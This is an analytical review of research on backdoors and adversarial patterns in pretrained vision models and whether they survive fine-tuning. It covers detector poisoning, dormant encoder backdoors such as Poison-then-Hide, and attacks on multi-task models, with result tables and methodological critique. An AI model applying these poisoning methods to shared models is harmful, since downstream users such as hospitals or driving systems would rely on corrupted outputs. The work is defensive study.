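Researchers had already found that a pattern computed from a clean pretrained model can still work after the model is fine-tuned. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) studies attackers who download a public backbone, use it to compute one faint pattern, and add that pattern to the images that other people's fine-tuned models receive. The attackers never alter the backbone, and they know nothing about the new task, its data or the fine-tuned weights.

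Let f₁(x) be the output of the backbone's first layer for picture x, and let δ be the pattern. The basic version of the attack looks for the δ that makes the average of

‖f₁(x + δ)‖²

as large as possible, while no pixel changes by more than 5% of its full range. The pattern floods the first layer with strong signals, and the later layers have to work with the result.

Ban and Dong chose the first layer because they found that the weights in the lowest layers changed least during fine-tuning. A pattern aimed at those layers therefore acts on nearly the same weights after fine-tuning as before. Patterns aimed at the middle layers worked better on ImageNet itself but worse on the ten downstream tasks.

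The table gives the share of pictures that the fine-tuned classifiers got wrong when the strongest version of the pattern was present.

| Pretrained backbone | Average error over ten tasks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.80% | 45.09% | 96.13% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.20% | 11.40% | 94.99% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 95.30% | 84.01% | 99.48% |

Ban and Dong call these figures attack success rates, but they also include pictures that the classifier would have got wrong without the attack. Such pictures can explain only a small part of the transformer's total. Its average error was 22.64% under the least effective of the older patterns they tried on it, so its ordinary error rate is unlikely to be much higher.

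The attack is easier than the one on detectors because any wrong answer counts and the pattern covers the whole picture. Making a clean detector draw a box labelled "banana" around a small patch is much harder, as the 0.70% for ViTAEv2-B suggests. But the experiment shows that surviving fine-tuning does not prove an attack relies on a backdoor, and the same problem applies to TransTroj's computed pattern.

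It also makes the partly retrained detector harder to interpret. The early stages that Liu and colleagues kept fixed respond to edges and textures, and a banana-textured patch still produces the same signals there after the later stages have changed. The remaining ASR of 10–20% could be what is left of the backdoor, or it could be the rate at which any retrained ResNet-50 detector mistakes this patch for a banana.

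Retraining a clean ResNet-50 backbone in the same way and testing it with the same trigger would separate the two. Liu and colleagues released their code with the journal version, so other researchers can run that test.

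## Detectors fine-tuned into new detectors

Instead of building a detector from a classifier, a developer can download one of the many free, complete detectors trained on COCO and fine-tune it on their own images. The task stays the same, and only the images and perhaps the list of classes change. In two tests of this kind of fine-tuning, from 2022 and 2023, backdoors that make a detector report false objects kept an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. Backdoors that hide objects survived fairly well, while those that relabel objects mostly failed.

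### Teaching a detector that a patch belongs to an object

*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) describes how to plant backdoors in detectors by altering only the training images. The boxes and labels are unchanged, so checking the annotations against the images would reveal no missing or invented objects. In the attacks by Chan and colleagues, the attacker also changes the annotations.

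For the generation attack, the researchers put a small patch of random noise at the centre of every hair dryer in COCO's training set. The detector learned to associate the patch with hair dryers, and later reported a hair dryer where there was only the patch. Hair dryers are rare in COCO, so the attack altered only 0.16% of the images, or fewer than 200.

For the disappearance attack, they scattered the patch over the background of training images. Training pushes a detector's confidence towards zero wherever there is no object, so the detector learned to treat the patch as background. When the patch then appeared on a person or a car, the confidence fell and the box vanished. The attack works on objects of any class, but it required altering many more images, 10% of the training set for the two YOLO detectors and all of it for the other two.

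The table gives the ASR before any fine-tuning, with the rate for a clean detector in brackets.

| Detector | Generation | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 99.1% (0%) | 93.5% (6.6%) |
| YOLOv8 | 96.3% (0%) | 85.9% (2.5%) |
| DETR | 94.2% (0%) | 50.7% (1.6%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.9% (0.4%) | 77.0% (2.5%) |

The bracketed figures provide a control, which the test of the banana-textured trigger on ResNet-50 lacked. A clean detector almost never mistakes the noise patch for a hair dryer, so the false hair-dryer detections come from the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues counted only objects at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch, so the objects that vanished from the detections were not simply covered up. The backdoors lowered each detector's clean mAP by less than one point.

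### Fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images

Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a backdoored detector on about 21,000 clean images. Most came from PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 object classes, and the rest were COCO's validation images. The generation attack still had an ASR of nearly 100%. The disappearance attack's ASR dropped slightly but stayed above 90%.

The paper does not specify the detector, which layers were trained or whether the head was replaced, so it is hard to judge how severe this test was. The detector was probably YOLOv3, the only one of the four with a disappearance ASR above 90% in the main results.

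They probably also kept the old head, with its 80 COCO classes. If the target class was still "hair dryer", as in the main experiments, the fine-tuned detector must have had an output for it, which a new head for VOC's 20 classes would lack. Keeping the old head is the simplest way to provide that output, and it would also suit the COCO images in the mixture.

Those 5,000 COCO images made up almost a quarter of the fine-tuning data. If hair dryers are as rare among them as in the training set, only about eight images showed one, so the fine-tuning data contained almost nothing that could change what the detector had learned about the class. The experiment therefore looks more like extra training on the original task than like a company adapting a detector to its own products.

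Cheng and colleagues also ran their COCO detector, without fine-tuning, on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The attack success rate was 97.5% for disappearance and 91.2% for generation, so unfamiliar scenes alone did little to weaken either backdoor.

### Four attacks moved from COCO to VOC

Chan and colleagues had already tested a simpler change of dataset. They poisoned a Faster R-CNN and a YOLOv3 on COCO, with "person" as the target class, then fine-tuned them on only clean VOC images and tested them on VOC images with the trigger. COCO's 80 classes include all 20 of VOC's, so the switch removed classes but added none.

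The last column below shows how well the same attack worked when they poisoned VOC's training images directly.

| Attack | Detector | ASR on COCO, before fine-tuning | ASR on VOC, after clean fine-tuning | ASR on VOC, poisoned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 93.8% | 98.1% |
| Generation | YOLOv3 | 95.8% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 80.0% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
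| Disappearance | YOLOv3 | 57.4% | 50.9% | 55.3% |
| Regional misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 62.8% | 18.1% | 88.2% |
| Regional misclassification | YOLOv3 | 59.4% | 17.6% | 75.7% |
| Global misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 47.4% | 13.9% | 61.5% |
| Global misclassification | YOLOv3 | 48.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% |

The direct comparison on VOC is useful because COCO contains many small objects, which lower the ASR of the relabelling attacks before any fine-tuning. In that comparison, the inherited disappearance backdoor was only about four points weaker than one planted directly, while the inherited regional misclassification backdoor was 58 to 70 points weaker.

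A developer would have had good reason to start from the COCO detector. After fine-tuning, the Faster R-CNN with the generation backdoor had a clean mAP of 75.6, compared with 69.6 for the one trained directly on poisoned VOC images.

Chan and colleagues report using a smaller initial learning rate for fine-tuning, which makes each weight update smaller, but they don't report which layers they trained. A VOC detector normally has 20 class outputs instead of 80, so they probably replaced at least the last classification layer. If so, the trigger still produced false "person" boxes after a new layer had learned to recognize people from clean images. The trigger's features must then have stayed close to those of real people, much as the latent backdoor keeps the features of a triggered face close to those of the target's face.

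### Why relabelling did not carry over

Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each backdoor has to recognise. The detector can generate an object as long as it still recognises the trigger, but to relabel one it has to combine the trigger with the features of the object underneath. Those features can change with the dataset even when the class name stays the same.

The paper's example is the class "tv", which includes computer monitors and laptops in VOC, whereas COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label only 5% of "tv" objects as people, compared with 38% of cars. This fits the explanation, but two classes are weak evidence for it.

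Competition from the true class may also matter. A trigger on an empty stretch of road only has to outweigh "background", while a trigger on a car has to outweigh features that the detector has just learned, from clean VOC images, to label as a car. A disappearance attack has to overcome the same features, but it succeeds once the confidence falls below 0.5, whereas a relabelling attack must also raise the confidence for "person" above 0.5.

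The generation backdoor's confidence also had further to fall. Before fine-tuning, its false objects had an average confidence above 0.95, compared with above 0.86 for relabelled objects in the regional attack and above 0.8 in the global one. Chan and colleagues tested neither explanation.

After fine-tuning, the relabelling triggers still did more harm than their low ASRs suggest. The global attack's trigger made the Faster R-CNN label few objects as people, but it lowered mAP against the true labels from 75.6 on clean images to 47.7. For YOLOv3, mAP fell from 81.2 to 44.6.

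A patch in the corner cannot cover most of the objects, so the detectors must have missed many of them, labelled them wrongly in other ways or reported them with less confidence. Similarly, in the Swedish road-sign experiment, the trigger still caused errors though the model no longer gave the attacker's chosen answers. Testing a clean detector with the same trigger would show how much of the loss comes from the backdoor.

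### What a shared detector contains that a classifier lacks

The banana-textured backdoor lost most of its effect when Liu and colleagues retrained part of the classifier's backbone, while the generation backdoors in COCO detectors lost only a few points. The two cases differ in their triggers, networks and training, so the gap does not measure the effect of starting from a detector. The way detectors work still suggests that a detector would pass on more of a backdoor than a classifier would, but this is an inference.

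A detector with a generation backdoor has already learned from boxes that contain the trigger, whereas a new head on a classifier's backbone learns only from boxes around real objects.

The user also keeps more of the network. In a Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network does not depend on the list of classes, so a user who changes that list does not need to replace it. This network can also carry part of the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues mapped its objectness scores and found that the trigger raised them on empty background in the generation attack and lowered them on real objects in the disappearance attack.

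A COCO detector's weights may also change less during fine-tuning than those of a backbone trained to classify whole images. The detector already locates objects well and only has to adjust to new images, while the backbone has to adapt before it can locate objects well.

Separating these effects would require fine-tuning the same backdoored detector several times, with the old head, with a new head, and with different layers frozen. Neither group reports this comparison.

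The two papers also do not test what happens when the user's classes no longer include "person" or "hair dryer". A disappearance backdoor like the one Cheng and colleagues planted should be less affected than a generation backdoor, because it needs no target class.

### Fine-tuning in newer attacks

Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *AnywhereDoor*, assume that the attacker trains a detector and distributes it for reuse through a model zoo, a public collection of trained models. They put many backdoors into one detector, so that the attacker can choose, when the detector is in use, whether to make it miss objects, mislabel them or report ones that aren't there. The attacker makes each choice by tiling a different faint pattern across the whole image.

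They tested fine-tuning as a defence, using a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC.

| Attack | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hide every object | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Invent objects | 88.8% | 82.8% |
| Relabel every object | 97.8% | 89.3% |
| Hide one chosen class | 86.2% | 76.5% |
| Relabel one chosen class as another | 80.6% | 69.6% |

Lu and colleagues do not say which images or layers they used for this fine-tuning. They present it as a way to clean the detector rather than adapt it, so the classes and the type of image probably stayed the same. That could explain why relabelling lost only 8 to 11 points here but collapsed when Chan and colleagues moved from COCO to VOC.

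Attacks on a chosen class lost the most effectiveness, and the attack that hides every object lost the least. This is consistent with the idea that a backdoor is more fragile when it depends on recognising a particular kind of object. The figure for the attack that invents objects is harder to compare, because Lu and colleagues count an image as a success whenever the number of boxes increases, whatever their labels.

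*DETOUR* (2026) also assumes that people download and reuse published detectors, because training one from scratch is expensive. However, its main experiments test a DETR as the attacker trained it, with no further training by a user. They support the claim that the attack works in the published detector, but they don't test whether it survives when a user adapts that detector.

The experiments do test a change in where the trigger appears. In the global misclassification attack, an ordinary patch backdoor trained with the patch always in the top-left corner had an ASR of 85.23% in that corner but averaged only 4.45% over positions across the image. Another backdoor used photographs of a mug as the trigger and varied the mug's position, size and viewing angle during training. Its ASR was 84.72% in the corner and averaged 82.60% across the image.

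This would help an attacker whose victim points the camera somewhere new, but it gives little indication of whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning, since a backdoor that responds to a mug anywhere in the picture can still fade when the victim changes the weights.

### A backdoor planted during the adaptation

Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector, meaning it looks for whatever classes the user names in a line of text. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* describes an attack on it that also involves a pretrained detector and a downstream task, but here the downloaded detector is clean. The user hires a contractor to adapt it to their own data, and the contractor plants the backdoor during that work.

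The contractor freezes the original weights and trains additional inputs, called prompts, along with a small network that adjusts them to each image. Together, these have about 0.2 million trainable parameters. On a vehicle image dataset, the trigger made the adapted detector label 79% of the other objects as buses. The detector's mAP on clean images rose from 61.5 before adaptation to 64.9, so the user would have seen an improvement.

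None of this backdoor comes from the shared weights, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether fine-tuned detectors inherit backdoors. Because the original weights never change, discarding the contractor's additions should remove the backdoor.

One of its results could still matter for inherited backdoors. When the authors changed the word "bus" in the text to "buses", the ASR fell from 79% to 71%. With "omnibus" it was 49%, and with "a bus" only 4%, though "a bus" also lowered clean mAP by two points. In an open-vocabulary detector, the target class is defined only by the words the user types. A backdoor in a published detector of this type might therefore work for one user and fail for another who describes the same objects differently. The authors suspect that an attacker could reduce this weakness by training on several versions of the class name.

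## Backdoors that become active only after full fine-tuning

TransTroj, which Wang and colleagues designed to survive full fine-tuning, is already active in the attacker's published encoder, so anyone who had the trigger could find the backdoor before building on the encoder. Other researchers have tried to make encoders that do not respond to the trigger until the user's own training on clean data activates the backdoor. Jin and colleagues tested this idea in *Poison-then-Hide* under conditions that are difficult for the attacker, with users who retrain every weight on images quite unlike those used in pretraining.

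### Earlier dormant backdoors

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which depends on the pictures just processed. In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) prepared a classifier so that the steps produced by clean pictures carry information about the steps that would teach the backdoor. A user who fine-tunes this classifier on clean pictures therefore also trains the backdoor. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate rose from 0.16% before fine-tuning to about 98% afterwards.

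In a ResNet-34 trained on ten ImageNet classes, this attack's ASR rose slightly with the number of trainable layers, while the latent backdoor's ASR fell steeply. Yao and colleagues had found a similar drop for the latent backdoor in their face model.

However, Ning and colleagues assumed that the attacker could collect pictures similar to the user's. Whether a dormant backdoor activates can depend on a specific feature of those pictures. They prepared one version of their attack for users whose digit images have a white border. Fine-tuning on such images raised the ASR to 99.84%, while fine-tuning on ordinary digits left it at 0.44%.

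*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) starts from a different observation, that further training on clean data often partly restores a backdoor that had been trained away. In its experiments, users kept the original classes, and the images changed only through artificial corruption such as noise or blur. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) presents FAB, a language-model attack that simulates the user's fine-tuning while planting the unwanted behaviour.

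### Teaching the encoder the user's task

The attacker in *Poison-then-Hide* guesses what the encoder will be used for and collects labelled pictures for that task. Jin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who expects a hospital to build a pneumonia detector and gathers chest X-rays from a public source.

The attacker then continues training a pretrained encoder jointly on classifying the clean pictures correctly and predicting the target class whenever the trigger appears. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, which the attacker computes in advance using models fine-tuned to imitate the user's. Before publishing the encoder, the attacker trains it further so that the trigger no longer produces the target class.

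This attacker needs to know more than BadEncoder's attacker, who can succeed with a single photograph of the target class. The attack requires images for the whole task, though they don't have to be the user's own.

### Five attacks on aerial photographs

In the main comparison, users fine-tuned every weight of an ImageNet encoder on RESISC, a collection of aerial photographs in 45 classes. The target class was "parking lot". The attacker and the user both had pictures from RESISC, but no picture was in both sets. These are the results for ResNet-50, averaged over five runs:

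| Attack | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.05% | 92.87% |
| FAB | 97.25% | 22.40% | 92.98% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 6.96% | 12.30% | 93.08% |
| NeuBA | 97.81% | 7.46% | 92.57% |
| Latent Backdoor | 1.27% | 2.26% | 92.46% |

The latent backdoor and NeuBA seem to have had no effect after fine-tuning. If the 45 classes are of equal size, about 2.2% of the pictures show parking lots, so a model that ignores the trigger would have an attack success rate of about 2.2%. For NeuBA, Jin and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success, and the fine-tuned model misclassified 7.43% of clean pictures.

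In CLIP's image encoder, Poison-then-Hide reached 60.41%, and none of the older attacks exceeded 9.29%.

Some of the older attacks were tested outside the conditions they were designed for. The latent backdoor works only if the user freezes layers, and Hibernated Backdoor had been tested on data much closer to the model's original training data. FAB was developed for language models, and Jin and colleagues do not describe how they adapted it to images. The comparison therefore shows that these attacks fail in this setting, but it is weaker evidence of how well a determined attacker could make them work.

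On two other tasks, FAB and Hibernated Backdoor did almost as well as the new attack:

| Task and encoder | FAB | Hibernated Backdoor | Poison-then-Hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet-18 | 52.33% | 53.81% | 54.10% |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17), ResNet-50 | 97.42% | 97.33% | 97.78% |

The abstract's figure of up to 97% matches the success rate on tumour slides, where the two older attacks came within half a percentage point. Poison-then-Hide does much better than the other attacks on aerial photographs and in CLIP. In CLIP, its success rate on tumour slides was 73.30%, compared with 59.88% for FAB, the best of the others.

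### Aerial photographs from another collection

An attacker rarely has pictures from the same collection as the user. Jin and colleagues therefore let the attacker keep RESISC but had the user fine-tune and test on UC Merced, another set of aerial photographs, with 21 classes. Both sets include parking lots.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | ASR | Flip rate | Best flip rate of an older targeted attack |
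|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.00% | 94.11% | 87.46% | 17.93% |
| CLIP | 92.27% | 61.04% | 48.91% | 0.62% |
| DINOv2 | 91.34% | 55.78% | 39.74% | 5.29% |

The backdoor survived the change of dataset in all three encoders, and the flip rates show that the trigger changed the models' answers. The two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, were harder to attack than ResNet-50. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features move further during clean fine-tuning. CLIP's flip rate also varied widely over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 66%.

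UC Merced differs measurably from RESISC. For pictures of the same class, the average features of UC Merced and RESISC were 2.7 times as far apart as those of two halves of RESISC. Still, both collections show the ground from above, and a parking lot looks much the same in both. The experiment supports the claim that the attack transfers between similar tasks, which is all that Jin and colleagues claim for it.

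### Why tumour slides need the flip rate

Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". The target class was "no tumour", because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment. In a harder version of this test, users fine-tuned ResNet-50 on slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from a fourth.

| Attack | ASR | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.94% | 71.81% |
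| Hibernated Backdoor | 88.34% | 63.26% |
| FAB | 87.75% | 58.34% |
| Latent Backdoor | 57.02% | 1.89% |

As in the invented stop-sign example, most of the latent backdoor's 57.02% comes from slides the model would have called "no tumour" without the trigger. Some of those slides probably showed tumours that the model missed, since its clean accuracy was only 83.34%.

By flip rate, FAB and Hibernated Backdoor also still worked here, on more than half of the tumour slides. Poison-then-Hide's flip rate was 8.55 points higher than Hibernated Backdoor's, but both rates varied by more than 12 points in either direction. In a further comparison over ten paired runs, Poison-then-Hide led by 3.56 points in plain ASR, which was unlikely to be chance but is small compared with its lead on aerial photographs.

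### Whether the published encoder ignored the trigger

The 0.01% in the RESISC comparison is limited evidence that the backdoor was dormant until the user fine-tuned the encoder. Before that fine-tuning, the model also classified only 2.09% of clean aerial photographs correctly, about what guessing among 45 classes would give. A model that cannot recognise parking lots may never predict "parking lot", however the trigger changes its features.

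Jin and colleagues do not explain the low accuracy, but perhaps the published encoder did not yet have a trained head for aerial photographs. On tumour slides, the published ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 54.77% and an attack success rate of 57.63%, both close to the 50% expected from chance.

Ning and colleagues give better evidence of dormancy because their digit classifier was 99.86% accurate, yet the trigger almost never worked, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.16%. For a user who has already fine-tuned an encoder, though, the ASR after fine-tuning matters more than how well the attacker hid the backdoor beforehand.

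### The shared-feature explanation

Jin and colleagues propose that the backdoor survives because it uses the same features as the clean task. Suppose an encoder recognises parking lots by painted lines and rows of cars. If the trigger acts through these features, fine-tuning would tend to keep them because the clean task depends on them, whereas it could, without reducing accuracy, alter features the clean task doesn't use. Wang and colleagues gave a similar reason for TransTroj's durability.

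They tested the explanation by saving copies of the encoder at different levels of clean accuracy but with similarly strong backdoors, then fine-tuning each copy. This was possible because the encoder learns the backdoor much faster than the task. During poisoning on RESISC, the ASR passed 90% while clean accuracy was still near 20%. Copies that had learned the clean task better tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.541.

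The correlation of 0.541 is moderate and accounts for about 29% of the variation in ASR (0.541² ≈ 0.29). The copies with higher accuracy had probably also trained for longer, so longer training could explain part of the correlation. Copies saved from the same run also resemble each other, so the reported p-value of about 0.001 overstates the evidence.

For Hibernated Backdoor, the correlation was −0.457, and the ASR stayed below 20% however well the encoder had learned the task. Jin and colleagues conclude that learning the clean task is necessary for their own attack but does not make every attack succeed. The negative correlation fits that conclusion, but it also shows that how well an encoder has learned the task is a poor measure of whether the backdoor shares the task's features, because an encoder can learn the task and the backdoor separately. Nobody directly measured whether the features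 overlap.

FAB's result on house numbers is harder to explain. Before fine-tuning, its encoder classified 11.93% of the digits correctly, barely better than guessing, but FAB's ASR after fine-tuning was within two points of Poison-then-Hide's. So on at least one task, a backdoor survived full fine-tuning about equally well in an encoder that had apparently not learned the task.

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of overlap to explain the opposite result, in which partial retraining weakened their banana backdoor. Both explanations could be true if the effect depends on how much the shared features have to change. An encoder that has already learned to classify aerial photographs needs little change to do so again, while a classifier's backbone needs more change to become good at detection. No experiment has tested this possibility.

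Jin and colleagues also derive conditions under which an attack that works in the attacker's simulated fine-tuning should work in the user's actual fine-tuning. They state that the derivation does not explain why clean training brings the backdoor back.

### How much the trigger does by itself

Poison-then-Hide depends heavily on its computed trigger. On RESISC, random noise, a wave pattern and the latent backdoor's trigger could all produce a high attack success rate during poisoning, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect.

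The attacker computes the successful trigger to fool models fine-tuned without any backdoor. Like Ban and Dong's patterns, it might therefore work on some users' models even if the encoder were clean. Jin and colleagues do not report testing the trigger on a clean ImageNet encoder fine-tuned in the same way.

Some of their other results suggest that the trigger alone accounts for only a small part of the 87.05%. Copies of the encoder saved during poisoning gave different attack success rates (ASR) after fine-tuning, so the state of the encoder must matter. When the researchers made backdoored models imitate a clean encoder and then fine-tuned them again, the ASR was between 6.70% and 19.93%. A clean encoder would probably score no higher, but this estimate comes from a test with another purpose.

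### From house numbers to handwritten digits

The clearest failure came when the style of the pictures changed. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers and MNIST contains handwritten digits, but both have the same ten classes. The target class in this test was the digit two.

| User fine-tunes on | Test pictures | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.37% | 45.22% |
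| SVHN | MNIST | 89.18% | 1.07% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.39% | 0.04% |

An attacker who correctly guessed both that the user would classify digits and the right class would still have failed completely. The plain attack success rate (ASR) in the last row was 10.37% only because about a tenth of the test images show the digit two.

The models in the middle row are the same ones that had a flip rate of 45.22% on house numbers. With no further training, their flip rate on handwritten digits was only 1.07%, so the trigger hardly works on those digits even when the backdoor is active. The 0.04% for users who fine-tuned on MNIST therefore does not show that their training removed the backdoor. Their models might still respond to the trigger on house numbers, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

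Noise in the test pictures also weakens the backdoor. On UC Merced, moderate random noise lowered the ASR from 93.88% to 78.24%, and stronger noise lowered it to 36.27%. But the stronger noise cut clean accuracy from 89.50% to 74.13%, which limits its use as a defense.

### The user's training data

More clean data did not remove the backdoor. In one test on images of house numbers, the attacker used 3,000 images and the user had about 200 times as many. The attack success rate (ASR) was 55.29%, slightly higher than when the attacker had 73,000 images.

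The specific pictures in the user's dataset mattered much more. On RESISC, Jin and colleagues gave the user clean, correctly labelled versions of some of the pictures the attacker had poisoned.

| Share of the poisoned pictures that the user also had | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.64% |
| 25% | 45.77% |
| 50% | 49.38% |
| 75% | 6.40% |
| 100% | 0.00% |

The results at 25% and 50% are very uneven. Their confidence intervals extend about 49 points in either direction, which suggests that the backdoor survived almost intact in some runs and disappeared in others.

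This finding is hard to explain by shared features alone, because the user's other RESISC pictures also show correctly labelled scenes of the same kinds, and training on those left the backdoor in place. The backdoor may depend partly on what the encoder has memorized about particular pictures. If an attacker poisons a popular public collection, users may train on the same pictures and unknowingly remove the backdoor.

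### LoRA

Jin and colleagues also used LoRA to adapt a ResNet-18 encoder to house numbers. The ASR was 54.98% and clean accuracy was 96.21%, close to the results of full fine-tuning on the same task. They ran only one configuration once and give no flip rate. The result shows that the backdoor can become active when the downloaded weights stay fixed and only the added ones train, but not how often that happens.

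### Evidence from another group

No one appears to have published an independent replication of *Poison-then-Hide*. Jin and colleagues released their code but not the backdoored encoders, so another group would have to make its own.

The closest outside evidence comes from *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method on CLIP. The attacker had only ImageNet images, and users adapted the encoder with LoRA to five other datasets, including ones of food, flowers and pets. On all five, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 1% before adaptation and above 99% afterwards.

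Li and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning, apparently on Caltech 101, with different classes for the attacker and the user. The attack success rate was 96.50%, far above the 60.41% that Poison-then-Hide reached in CLIP on aerial photographs. The tasks differ, though, and they gave users only 16 training pictures per class by default, which leaves less training that could disturb a backdoor.

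Li and colleagues say that their attacker needs no knowledge of the user's task, but they targeted the first class of each dataset and do not explain how an attacker could target a class without knowing that the user would have it. They report no flip rate, although with dozens or hundreds of classes this should change the figures little. More importantly, their main results lack the control missing from *Poison-then-Hide*, the trigger's ASR on a clean encoder after the same fine-tuning.

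Both groups tested only classifiers. Success rates in classifiers are a poor guide to what happens in a detector, as the results showed when Liu and colleagues transferred older backdoors from one to the other.

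## Models trained or merged for several vision tasks

In the experiments so far, weights passed from one task to the next. Some models perform several tasks with the same weights, so an attacker who poisons the data for one task might also affect the others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe the usual design as a shared base with separate output layers for each task. In the earlier notation, with one head gₖ for each task k, this is

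answer to task k = gₖ(f(x))

Every answer depends on f, so a trigger that changes the features could affect every task.

### A model that takes its task from an example

*Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) studied a vision transformer that has no separate heads and treats every task as turning one picture into another. Its input is a two-by-two grid. The top row is an example, such as a photograph of a rainy street and the same photograph without the rain. The bottom row holds the user's picture and an empty space, which the model fills in. Given the rain example, the model removes rain from the user's picture. If the example pairs a photograph with a map of distances, the model estimates distances instead, using the same weights.

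The model learns to do this by reconstructing randomly hidden patches of the result pictures from everything still visible. When the model is used, the whole result is missing, and only the example indicates what belongs there.

The attacker downloads such a model, trains it further on poisoned data and republishes it. The trigger is a green square in the user's picture, and the attacker wants the model to output an entirely green picture. The example in the top row stays clean because an attacker may have no control over it.

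In the first attack, the attacker poisons one task to make the model produce green only when the trigger appears with an example of that task. In the second, the attacker poisons two tasks, hoping the model learns a general rule that also applies to other tasks, including ones it never trained on.

Abad and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training pictures for the chosen task. This came to 5,000 for semantic segmentation (which assigns a class to every pixel), 3,250 for deraining and 121 for low-light enhancement (which brightens dark photographs). The 121 pictures equal 0.06% of the 191,517 used in the original pretraining, but poisoned pictures made up a much larger share of the attacker's own training data.

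### Which other tasks suffered

The table gives each backdoored model's score without and with the trigger, and higher scores are better for every task. For the two segmentation tasks, the score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. For depth estimation, it is the share of pixels whose predicted distance is roughly right. For the other tasks, it is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how close the result is to the correct picture.

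| Task tested | Original model, no trigger | Segmentation poisoned | Low-light enhancement poisoned | Deraining poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | 0.49 | 0.48 → 0.05 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.49 → 0.48 |
| Single-object segmentation (never trained) | 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.02 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| Depth estimation | 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.56 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Low-light enhancement | 22.26 | 21.63 → 14.95 | 22.00 → 12.84 | 22.26 → 18.19 |
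| Deraining | 27.01 | 26.10 → 20.54 | 25.67 → 21.72 | 25.67 → 11.90 |
| Denoising | 22.89 | 21.01 → 13.19 | 21.92 → 16.19 | 21.67 → 15.05 |

Poisoning segmentation did the most damage. With the trigger, the segmentation score was 89.80% below the original model's (the abstract gives 89.90%). Single-object segmentation failed almost completely and depth estimation lost much of its accuracy, although the attacker had poisoned neither. Abad and colleagues suggest that these tasks rely on similar information about a picture's contents. Poisoning 3,250 deraining pictures hardly affected depth estimation, so the number of poisoned pictures probably isn't the whole reason.

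The other two backdoors had little effect on segmentation and depth estimation, but they did harm denoising. Denoising PSNR fell to 29% below the original model's when Abad and colleagues poisoned low-light enhancement and 34% below when they poisoned deraining. They count a loss of more than 30% as a successful attack, yet conclude that these backdoors had little effect outside their own tasks. Percentages understate the change because decibels are logarithmic. A fall from 21.92 to 16.19 dB means that the squared error grew almost fourfold.

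The damage may depend on what kind of picture a task produces. Low-light enhancement, deraining and denoising all produce photographs, and poisoning one of them mainly affected the others. In a further experiment that fits this pattern, Abad and colleagues planted the backdoor through a task new to the model, colouring black-and-white pictures. The trigger then lowered scores on the three photographic tasks by 5 to 11 decibels but left both segmentation scores unchanged. They attribute segmentation's resistance to its large share of the pretraining data. Another possibility is that the model uses the example result to decide whether the backdoor applies. But the segmentation backdoor also harmed the photographic tasks, so any separation between the two kinds of task works in only one direction.

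### Why a damaged picture is weaker evidence than a chosen label

The attacker wanted a green picture, but these scores measure only how far the output is from the correct output. A blurred photograph or a map with the wrong classes would also lower them. The ASR of a targeted attack measures how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, which seldom appears by accident if the attacker chose it well.

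Abad and colleagues also do not report how the original model performs on pictures with the green square. In the photographic tasks, the square alone could do considerable damage. Suppose a perfect denoiser receives a mid-grey picture with a pure green square over a tenth of its area, and leaves the square in place, as a good denoiser should. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, every colour value inside the square is wrong by 0.5, so

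mean squared error = 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.025) ≈ 16 decibels

This estimate is close to the two denoising scores of 16.19 and 15.05, and this denoiser has no backdoor. The estimate is crude because real photographs are not uniformly grey and the square's stated size, 10% of the input, may refer to its width. The square also does not always lower the score this much, as the deraining score of 21.72 shows.

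The effect of segmentation poisoning on depth and single-object segmentation is more convincing. The same square barely harmed those tasks in the other two backdoored models, so the square alone cannot explain why performance on them collapsed in the segmentation-poisoned model.

### How far the second attack reached

Abad and colleagues tested an attack meant to reach any task by poisoning two tasks in sequence, making six models from different pairs and orders. In three models, all with segmentation as one of the poisoned tasks, the trigger reduced the single-object segmentation score to zero. In a fourth, they poisoned deraining first and segmentation second, and the trigger did not affect single-object segmentation.

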